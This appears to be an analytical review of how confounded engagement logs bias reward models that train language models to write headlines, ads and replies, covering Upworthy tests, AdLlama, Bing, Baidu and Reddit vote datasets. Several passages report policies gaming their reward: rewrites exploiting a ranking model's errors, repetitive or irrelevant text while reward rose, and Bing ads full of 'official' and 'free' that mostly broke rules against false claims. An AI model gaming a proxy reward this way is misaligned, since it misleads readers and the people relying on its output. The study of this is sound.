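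Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives 8,499 training headlines for the mock log, but the summary table gives 7,285, and only the smaller number matches the stated 26% of the experimental set. The text also gives 27,745 as the number of headlines in all the significant pairs, but in the table that total is 46,330 and 27,745 is the training portion, which fits the 60% split.

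The paper makes a more substantive error when it dates a rise in traffic to the end of 2023 and links it to a US election. The archive ends in April 2015. The date is presumably a slip for 2013, but neither year had a presidential or congressional general election. A rise in late 2013 more likely reflects Upworthy's own growth, since Matias and colleagues note that people were then calling it the fastest-growing media company in the world. Those months also fall within the period of faulty randomisation. Loghmani's count of headline tests is almost identical to the one Ye and colleagues obtained from the full archive, so both studies appear to include the faulty tests.

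### When the validation set shares the confounder

Loghmani tried different strengths, $\lambda$, for the penalty on large weights in the final layer. The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to pick the value that predicts best on validation data, which the model has not trained on. For the mock log, the validation data were also single headlines with their raw click-through rates. The model with $\lambda=18{,}000$ predicted these rates best, but the model with $\lambda=50{,}000$ ranked the randomised test pairs best.

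Monthly click trends may explain this. Some months had much higher click-through rates than others, and the monthly averages in the training and validation data were correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. A model that learned which months had high rates would therefore predict the validation data well. But this wouldn't help it choose between two headlines from the same test, because both date from the same month. It can also make those choices worse if the model learns to recognise a high-click month by the headline style common at the time.

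Loghmani measured how much the models relied on these trends by correlating the monthly averages of their predictions with the actual monthly click-through rates. The correlation rose as the penalty went from weak to moderate, then fell as the penalty became stronger. Ranking was best at penalties well beyond this fall. Larger models generally needed stronger penalties, and with $\lambda$ fixed, increasing model size eventually made the ranking worse.

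A company that chooses between models using held-out data from a confounded log will tend to choose a confounded model. If it used held-out bookings from the invented rental log, for example, the company would tend to favour a reward model that credited "affordable" with 14.7 points. A fairly small set of randomised pairs would be a better guide. With 1,000 independent pairs, the company could measure each model's ranking accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. However, 50,000 was the best value only in hindsight, and Loghmani acknowledges that companies often lack such data.

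Confounding may not explain all of the difference between 18,000 and 50,000. A strong penalty pulls every prediction towards the average, which increases the squared error even if the order of the headlines doesn't change, whereas the area under the curve depends only on that order. The penalty with the lowest validation loss could therefore be weaker than the one that ranks headlines best, even in a log without confounding. Ranking headlines from different articles within the validation log would be one way to check. If that ranking were also best at about 50,000, the choice of measure would explain the difference, but if it were best at about 18,000, confounding would be the better explanation.

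### What the gap includes

The difference between 0.82 and 0.74 may partly reflect sample size rather than confounding, because the mock log had only about a quarter as many headlines. Ye and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much sample size matters. When they increased their training data from 20% to 70% of the headline tests, their accuracy at picking the best headline rose from 44% to 46%, compared with 33% for guessing. Their lead over guessing grew by about a fifth with 3.5 times as much data. In Loghmani's study, the lead grew by a third, from 0.24 to 0.32, with 3.8 times as many headlines. If the two measures respond to data in the same way, which is uncertain, sample size would explain about half of the difference.

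The loss function also differed, and Jiang and colleagues had already found in their work on advertisements that the pairwise loss was better at ranking similar texts. A cleaner experiment would train both models with the same loss on 7,285 headlines each. One model's headlines would come from 7,285 different tests, and the other's from about 3,640 tests with two headlines each. Every click-through rate would be measured relative to its test's average.

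These differences probably exaggerate the harm from confounding in the mock log, but a real log could be more confounded. In the mock log, chance decided which headline was kept and which visitors saw it, so the confounding came mainly from differences between articles, dates and audiences. In a real log, by contrast, editors would have chosen which headlines to publish, and a recommendation system might have shown each one to the readers most likely to click, and more often once it started doing well.

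Testing only significant pairs makes the task easier for both models. The headline tests contain at least 140,000 possible pairs, so Loghmani kept at most 30% of them. With about 3,100 views per headline and an average click-through rate of 1.35%, two headlines must differ by nearly 0.6 percentage points to reach significance, which is over 40% of the average rate. The models are probably less accurate on pairs with smaller differences, which a company also has to choose between. Some of the significant differences will also be due to chance, particularly because editors could stop a test while one headline happened to be ahead.

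Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu tested a language model trained on five years of the most successful marketing emails from the wine retailer Wine Access. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, the model's emails performed about as well as those written by people and cost far less. Chicago Booth reports elsewhere that this was one of three randomised two-week trials that drew on the newsletter's 27,500 subscribers. Each newsletter features one wine, so an email in the training data may have been successful because the wine was appealing. The model was still useful despite this risk, but the trial didn't compare it with one trained on randomised data, so it couldn't show how much confounding had reduced the model's performance.

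### Fine-tuning on the experiments themselves

A company that has run many tests can train on them directly. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe how Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra did this in a 2024 paper called *Causal Alignment*. Click-through rates from different experiments are not comparable, because audiences, seasons and placements differ. The method therefore learns only from comparisons within an experiment. Take three versions of a message from one test and call them $L$, $M$ and $H$, from lowest to highest performance. The model learns that changing $M$ into $H$ is better than changing $M$ into $L$:

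$$P(H\succ L\mid M)=\sigma\big(s_\theta(H;M)-s_\theta(L;M)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, where $s_\theta(H;M)$ is the score for replacing $M$ with $H$. A language model then proposes rewrites of an existing message, and the trained model ranks them. According to Loghmani, the resulting email subject lines had higher click-through rates than those written by people.

Randomised data remove the confounding but do not stop a model from exploiting other errors in the reward. Lee and colleagues at Meta and the University of Michigan used a ranking model to guide repeated rounds of rewriting, then scored the results with a second ranking model trained on different experiments. The second model scored the rewrites 0.36 higher than the original drafts after one round, but only 0.22 higher after two rounds and 0.16 higher after three. The first model's scores remained high throughout,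 so the later rounds were mostly exploiting its particular errors.

In *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard fine-tuning on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The word may well have attracted clicks in the original tests, where it was rare, but those tests could not measure how readers would respond to a site that used it in almost half its headlines. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model together with tested hypotheses about why people engage, such as that they respond to headlines that leave a question open. According to a summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation, this increased engagement, avoided click-bait and helped the models generalise better, especially when they had little training data.

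### Combining predictions with adaptive tests

Even a model trained on thousands of experiments often picks the wrong headline. Ye and colleagues split 17,681 Upworthy tests into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for evaluation, and measured how often each method picked the headline with the highest click-through rate.

| Method | Accuracy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.0% | – |
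| Asking GPT-4, with two examples | 40.0% | $15.87 |
| Regression on OpenAI's text representations | 46.3% | $0.29 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 46.9% | $3 |

A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o reached 48.8%, but running it on the evaluation set alone cost $71.77. Survey respondents did no better than guessing, even on pairs with a significant difference. These models are from 2024 and well behind current ones, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for judging what is now possible. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also uses the Upworthy tests and finds that a language model's raw predictions are biased as well as noisy. Averaging many predictions would therefore not remove the bias.

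Ye and colleagues instead use the predictions as a starting point for a live test. Upworthy's own tests used about 23% of its traffic, much of it on headlines that turned out to be weak. An adaptive test reduces this waste by moving traffic towards better headlines as results arrive, but it normally begins by treating all headlines as equally good. LOLA gives it a better start by treating the model's forecast $m$ as if it came from $n_0$ earlier views. After $t$ views in total, of which a given headline has had $n$ views and $c$ clicks, the algorithm calculates two optimistic estimates of that headline's click-through rate:

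$$U_1=\frac{c}{n}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}},\qquad U_2=\frac{c+n_0m}{n+n_0}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n+n_0}}.$$

The square roots give a bonus to headlines with few views, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The algorithm takes the smaller of the two estimates for each headline, then shows the next visitor the headline with the largest result.

Suppose the model forecasts 3% for a headline whose true rate is 1%, and $n_0$ is 1,000. After 1,000 real views with 10 clicks, the combined rate in $U_2$ is 2%. After 9,000 views with 90 clicks, it is 1.2%. A confounded forecast therefore loses influence as real clicks accumulate. Because $U_1$ ignores the forecast, taking the smaller estimate corrects an overrated headline sooner, but it doesn't protect a good headline that the model underrates. Ye and colleagues consider that less of a risk, since each test has several weaker headlines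 and only one best.

They chose $\alpha$ and $n_0$ using past tests, so an unreliable model should get a small $n_0$. In simulations based on the archive, LOLA gained the following advantages in clicks:

| Compared with | Little traffic | More traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing all headlines equally, then using the winner | 8–9% | 4–5% |
| An adaptive test without forecasts | 6–7% | 2–3% |
| The fine-tuned model without a test | About equal | 4–5% |

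The forecasts are most useful when there is too little traffic for a proper test. The journal *Marketing Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

Lee and colleagues extend the approach to text written by a language model. For each existing message, the language model writes five variants, the ranking model ranks them, and the language model uses the ranking to write five more. After human review, the best candidates enter an adaptive test. The largest trial tested 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by the system, on 5.1 million recipients. The best machine-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. In two further trials, on a push notification and another email, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

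These improvements are large, but they provide little evidence of how well the ranking model works. Of the 50 versions, the one it ranked first finished 43rd, and its top ten contained none of the six that beat the best human version. Its top thirty contained five of the six, which a random ordering would match or beat about 22% of the time. The system also had many more attempts than the human writers. Even if both were equally good, a machine-written version would have come first in all three trials about 48% of the time. None of the trials included machine-written versions produced without the ranking model, so the gains may have come mostly from testing many candidates.

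Adaptive tests can also confound the data they produce. Suppose two subject lines are equally good. On Monday each goes to 1,000 people, and 20% open it. On Tuesday, when 30% of people open either version, the system sends the first to 1,800 people and the second to only 200. Over both days, the first has an open rate of 26.4% and the second 21.7%, although the wording made no difference. A company that trained a reward model on the combined totals would treat the effect of the day as an effect of the wording. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their two smaller trials by comparing versions only on the first batch, when each received the same share of traffic.

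## What deployed systems show

Several companies have trained language models on engagement logs and then tested them on live traffic. These tests are randomised, so they measure causal effects on readers, but they compare whole systems rather than the rewards used to train them. The largest test published so far is of AdLlama, which Jiang and colleagues trained at Meta to write advertisements.

### How Meta built AdLlama's reward

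AdLlama rewords text that an advertiser has written. Its reward model was trained on data from an older Meta tool, Multiple Text Options, in which advertisers typed several versions of an ad themselves. Each training pair compared versions of one ad with the same image, title and targeting criteria, so the reward avoids some large confounders, such as the difference in click-through rates between property ads and restaurant ads.

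Jiang and colleagues conclude that they can attribute any remaining difference in click-through rate directly to the text, but that inference relies on people being randomly assigned to versions. The tool instead tests the versions automatically and shifts delivery towards those that engage people most. Shared targeting criteria determine who may see an ad, but not who sees each version or when.

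Suppose half of an ad's audience clicks on 4% of the ads they see and the other half on 1%, whatever the wording. The delivery system shows two versions equally often, but 70% of the first version's views come from frequent clickers, compared with 30% of the second's. The click-through rates are then 3.1% and 1.9%, although the wording made no difference. Such differences in delivery only add noise to the reward if they are unrelated to wording, but they bias it if, for example, the system tends to show texts that mention discounts to people who click on many ads.

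The versions of an ad compete for the same audience, even if an advertiser credits a text with helping the system find the right readers, which would make delivery a mediator, not a confounder. In the example, the ad as a whole gets clicks on 2.5% of its views, and rewriting the second version in the style of the first would not change this.

The reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate in about 57% of held-out pairs. Noise in the labels limits the accuracy any model could reach. If two texts have true rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the minimum for inclusion, the text with the higher true rate will also have the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time. But the held-out pairs came from the same delivery system as the training data, so a model could also score well by learning which wording that system shows to people who click often.

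During reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising after the texts started to become repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop training, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgements. A second model can reveal errors specific to the first model's training sample, but not a delivery bias that affects both parts of the data.

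### The ten-week test

The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Of these advertisers, 17,217 were randomly assigned to AdLlama and the rest to an imitation model. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. Meta trained the imitation model to copy curated rewrites, some by a larger language model and some by people, and then made AdLlama by adding reinforcement learning on click-through rates.

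Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those without it (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for the advertisers' earlier click-through rates and other characteristics. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a 13% difference. Clicks per advertiser rose, while the number of times people saw their ads did not change detectably.

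The live test is good evidence that the whole system worked better than its predecessor. It doesn't show that the reward was free of confounding, because no group of advertisers received a model trained with a differently corrected reward. Suppose the reward favours three habits of phrasing. Two of them raise clicks by 4% and 5%, while the third lowers clicks by 2% but appears to raise them in the log because of how the system delivered the ads that used it. A live test would show a gain of about 7%, but it wouldn't show that a better reward could have gained 9%.

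Clicks are also only a proxy for the purchases advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a precise signal for each text. The higher click-through rate doesn't show that advertisers sold more.

### The part played by advertisers

AdLlama only suggests text, which advertisers can select, edit or ignore while creating an ad. They can also ask for more suggestions, with a limit of five versions per ad. The measured click-through rate covers all the new ads in the test that sought an immediate response, including any whose text the advertiser wrote alone. If half of the views were of text advertisers wrote alone, and AdLlama had no influence on that text, the click-through rate for the other half would have to rise by about 13% to produce the overall gain of 6.7%.

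Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations (about 19.9 each instead of 16.8) but no more ads, which suggests they preferred its text. The extra variations also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. If the true click-through rates of an ad's versions have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, and the system always finds the best version, going from three versions per ad to an average of three and a half would raise the click-through rate by about 1%. More choice could therefore explain some of the 6.7% gain, but probably not most of it.

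The advertiser's choice also gives some protection against a confounded reward. The owner of a luxury villa is unlikely to accept a text that calls it affordable. But an advertiser could easily miss a less obvious mistake, such as a tone that suits other products better. The test doesn't show how AdLlama's texts would perform if a company published them without this check.

Jiang and colleagues note that their reward does not account for the advertiser's choice, and suggest weighting click-through rates by the chance that an advertiser would select the text. They also suggest retraining on the results of ads that the model helped write. Those results would also be confounded if, for example, advertisers with strong offers tended to keep the suggestions that mentioned urgency. Comparing versions of the same ad would remove this bias, but not the effect of delivery.

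### Search advertising at Microsoft and Baidu

Microsoft used reinforcement learning to generate text advertisements for its search engine, Bing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, trained a click model on about 207 million logged examples of ads written by people. Position is an important confounder in search advertising because people click more on ads at the top of the page. The researchers gave the click model each ad's position during training, then scored every new ad as if it were in first place.

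Using the recorded position as an input removes the direct advantage of a high position. However, position may also depend on the advertiser's bid and on how attractive the ad is. If so, an ad with weak wording that still reached first place probably had another advantage, such as a well-known brand. Comparing only ads in first place could then make good wording look less useful than it is.

When the policy in the Bing experiments pursued such a reward without restrictions on wording, nearly every ad it generated contained words like "official" and "free", and 84% broke at least one of the rules the researchers had written to prevent false claims. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat this as a problem of honesty, but confounding may have contributed. People who search for a brand by name often want its official site and would click on it whatever the ad said. Giving the model the search query should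 help with this confounder, but 89% of ads broke a rule in that version. The words may really attract clicks, or their high scores may come from other differences between advertisers.

To write the rules, the researchers estimated how much each common word or two-word phrase contributed to the predicted click rate, then reviewed the most influential ones by hand. The model could use "lowest price" only if the product's web page did, and "official" only if the web page or the original ad did. These rules reduced violations to 0.5% for ads written without a query. A similar rule would keep "affordable" out of text about luxury rentals, but it would not correct the word's score, and it would miss any confounded phrase that reviewers considered harmless.

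The live test lasted 8.8 days, with more than 3.5 million page views for each system. Microsoft added the new model's ads to a pool of candidates, and a separate click predictor chose which one to display. Clicks rose by 1.31% and revenue by 1.68%. In a parallel comparison, adding ads from a newer language model trained without reinforcement learning had raised clicks by 1.63% over the previous system. A larger pool of candidates can therefore produce a gain of this size even when the model that writes the ads isn't trained with a learned reward, so the test provides little evidence about how good that reward was.

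A recent system at the Chinese search company Baidu optimises conversions as well as clicks. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 400,000 search ads. The model's main reward is a forecast of how often showing the ad leads to a click and then a conversion, such as a purchase. The forecasting model uses the search query, information about the ad, and the text. It learns by a standard method from all displayed ads, not only those that people clicked, which addresses the selective feedback that arises because conversions are visible only after a click. The paper describes no correction for an ad's position or for differences in who saw it.

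Adding the conversion reward during training raised the forecast conversion rate from 0.128% to 0.450%, but the texts became repetitive and less accurate or relevant. Adding rewards for variety and quality largely fixed these problems but lowered the forecast to 0.203%, so the final system lost about three quarters of the predicted gain. Some of the lost gain may have existed only in the forecast, but the experiment can't show how much.

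In the live test, RELATE's conversion rate was 9.19% higher than that of the old production model. A model that Baidu had fine-tuned on curated ads, including ones with many clicks, gained 5.25% over the same baseline, so RELATE's conversion rate was about 3.7% higher than that model's. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant but don't give the test's duration or sample size. The old production model had also learned from ads with high click-through rates, so all three systems used engagement data, and none used a reward from randomised comparisons.

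### Pairing rules for forum votes

Researchers have also built training data from votes on public forums, where the main concern is unequal exposure. An answer posted early has more time to collect votes, and a high score can attract more. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove these advantages, and researchers have handled them differently in the main datasets.

| Dataset | How it forms pairs | Rule about time |
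|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Stack Exchange (2021) | Two answers to one question with different rounded scores | None stated |
| Anthropic, Reddit (2021) | Two comment threads that differ only in the last comment; more upvotes wins | None stated |
| DialogRPT (2020) | Two replies to the same comment, with a minimum gap in feedback | Posted within one hour of each other |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Two direct replies to the same post; higher score wins | The winner must be the later reply |

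*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes how Anthropic used votes to prepare models for later training on smaller sets of human judgements. For Stack Exchange, each answer's score was $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$ rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes scored −1. Rounding removes many pairs with similar vote counts. For example, answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they don't form a pair. But the score doesn't adjust for age, so an answer with 40 upvotes ranks above one with 10 even if it is three years older.

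Training on votes first made the models more accurate when they had few human judgements to learn from. With 500 pairs of judgements, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher if the model had first learned to label each text "good" or "bad" instead of ranking the two. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* suggests that a model trained to rank has to unlearn rankings that don't suit the new task. Both versions used the same votes, so the difference isn't evidence about exposure. Later training on human judgements could correct some of the bias from votes, so training on votes first is safer than using them as the final reward.

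*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses confounding more directly. Its system, DialogRPT, learned from 133 million pairs, most of them based on how many replies or votes Reddit comments received. The paper lists forum popularity, timing, visibility and social influence as factors that can distort these counts. Pairing only replies posted within an hour of each other reduces differences in timing but doesn't remove them. A reply posted after five minutes can still be paired with one posted after fifty, when many readers of a fast-moving discussion have left.

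They acknowledge that some confounding may remain within pairs, and they also collected judgements that votes could not influence. Five people compared the two replies in each of 1,000 pairs written by a language model. The models trained on Reddit feedback had been right in 68% to 75% of held-out Reddit pairs, depending on the type of feedback, but a combination of them agreed with the judges only 63% of the time. Some of this drop may be due to confounding, but the models had also learned from human replies and now had to rank machine-written ones. Adding a model that recognised human-like writing raised agreement to 79%.

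The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, has a stricter rule and includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. This is meant to exclude pairs in which the earlier comment could have scored higher because it was visible for longer. One item in the dataset's documentation reverses the rule, but the introduction and the recorded time differences confirm this version. Each comment also needs a score of at least 2, and the post at least 10.

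The rule removes the simplest advantage of early comments, but it also makes the later comment the winner of every pair. Suppose the phrase "as others have said" has no effect on votes but appears in 10% of later comments and 2% of earlier ones. Among pairs where exactly one comment has the phrase, that comment wins about 84% of the time. A reward model would learn to favour the phrase, along with anything else typical of late comments.

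Giving the model the posting times would not solve this, because the later comment won every pair in the dataset, leaving no overlap in posting order between winners and losers. A company with the complete log could also keep the pairs that the earlier comment won and include posting times as inputs. The later comment may also have had more exposure, for example if it appeared just as the discussion became popular. Stanford warns that public scores influence later votes, so a comment that gets a few lucky early votes may continue to gain.

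Preference research still uses the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on four of its forums and measures success with SteamSHP, a reward model that Stanford trained partly on the same dataset. SteamSHP might therefore score a policy higher for having learned to sound like a late comment. Independent judgements, like those Gao and colleagues collected, would be a better check.

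### What a live test can settle

A live test can show whether a reward was useful enough to improve on the existing system. If most of what AdLlama's reward favoured had been harmful, the model would probably not have raised click-through rates. But the test measures the reward together with the drift penalty, the rules on wording, the people who choose texts and the algorithm that delivers those texts. Any of these can mask the effect of a bad reward or produce a gain by itself.

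The result also depends on how many advertisers use the system. In Meta's test, ads from both groups of advertisers could compete for the same readers' attention. If ads written with AdLlama took some clicks from the other group's ads, the gain would shrink once every advertiser had the model.

To measure the harm from confounding, a company would have to train two policies that differ only in how it corrected the reward, and test them against each other. If the test were as precise as Meta's experiment, it would need about 600,000 advertisers, roughly 18 times as many as Meta's had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference in click-through rate.

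When the reward predicts a rate, an easier check is to compare the prediction with the live result. Baidu's predicted rate was 59% higher for the final system than for a version trained only on length and format. The live test used other baselines, so it doesn't show how much of that predicted gain was real. A live gain smaller than the predicted one would be a warning sign, although over-optimisation could cause it as well as confounding.

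Randomising individual texts tests the reward more directly than comparing whole systems. For example, a company could run an adaptive test like those of Lee and colleagues and compare the reward model's ranking with results from the first batch, which is divided evenly among the texts. Lee and colleagues trained their ranking model on the advertiser's past experiments, so unlike AdLlama's reward, it didn't depend on a log in which an algorithm had chosen who saw which ad.
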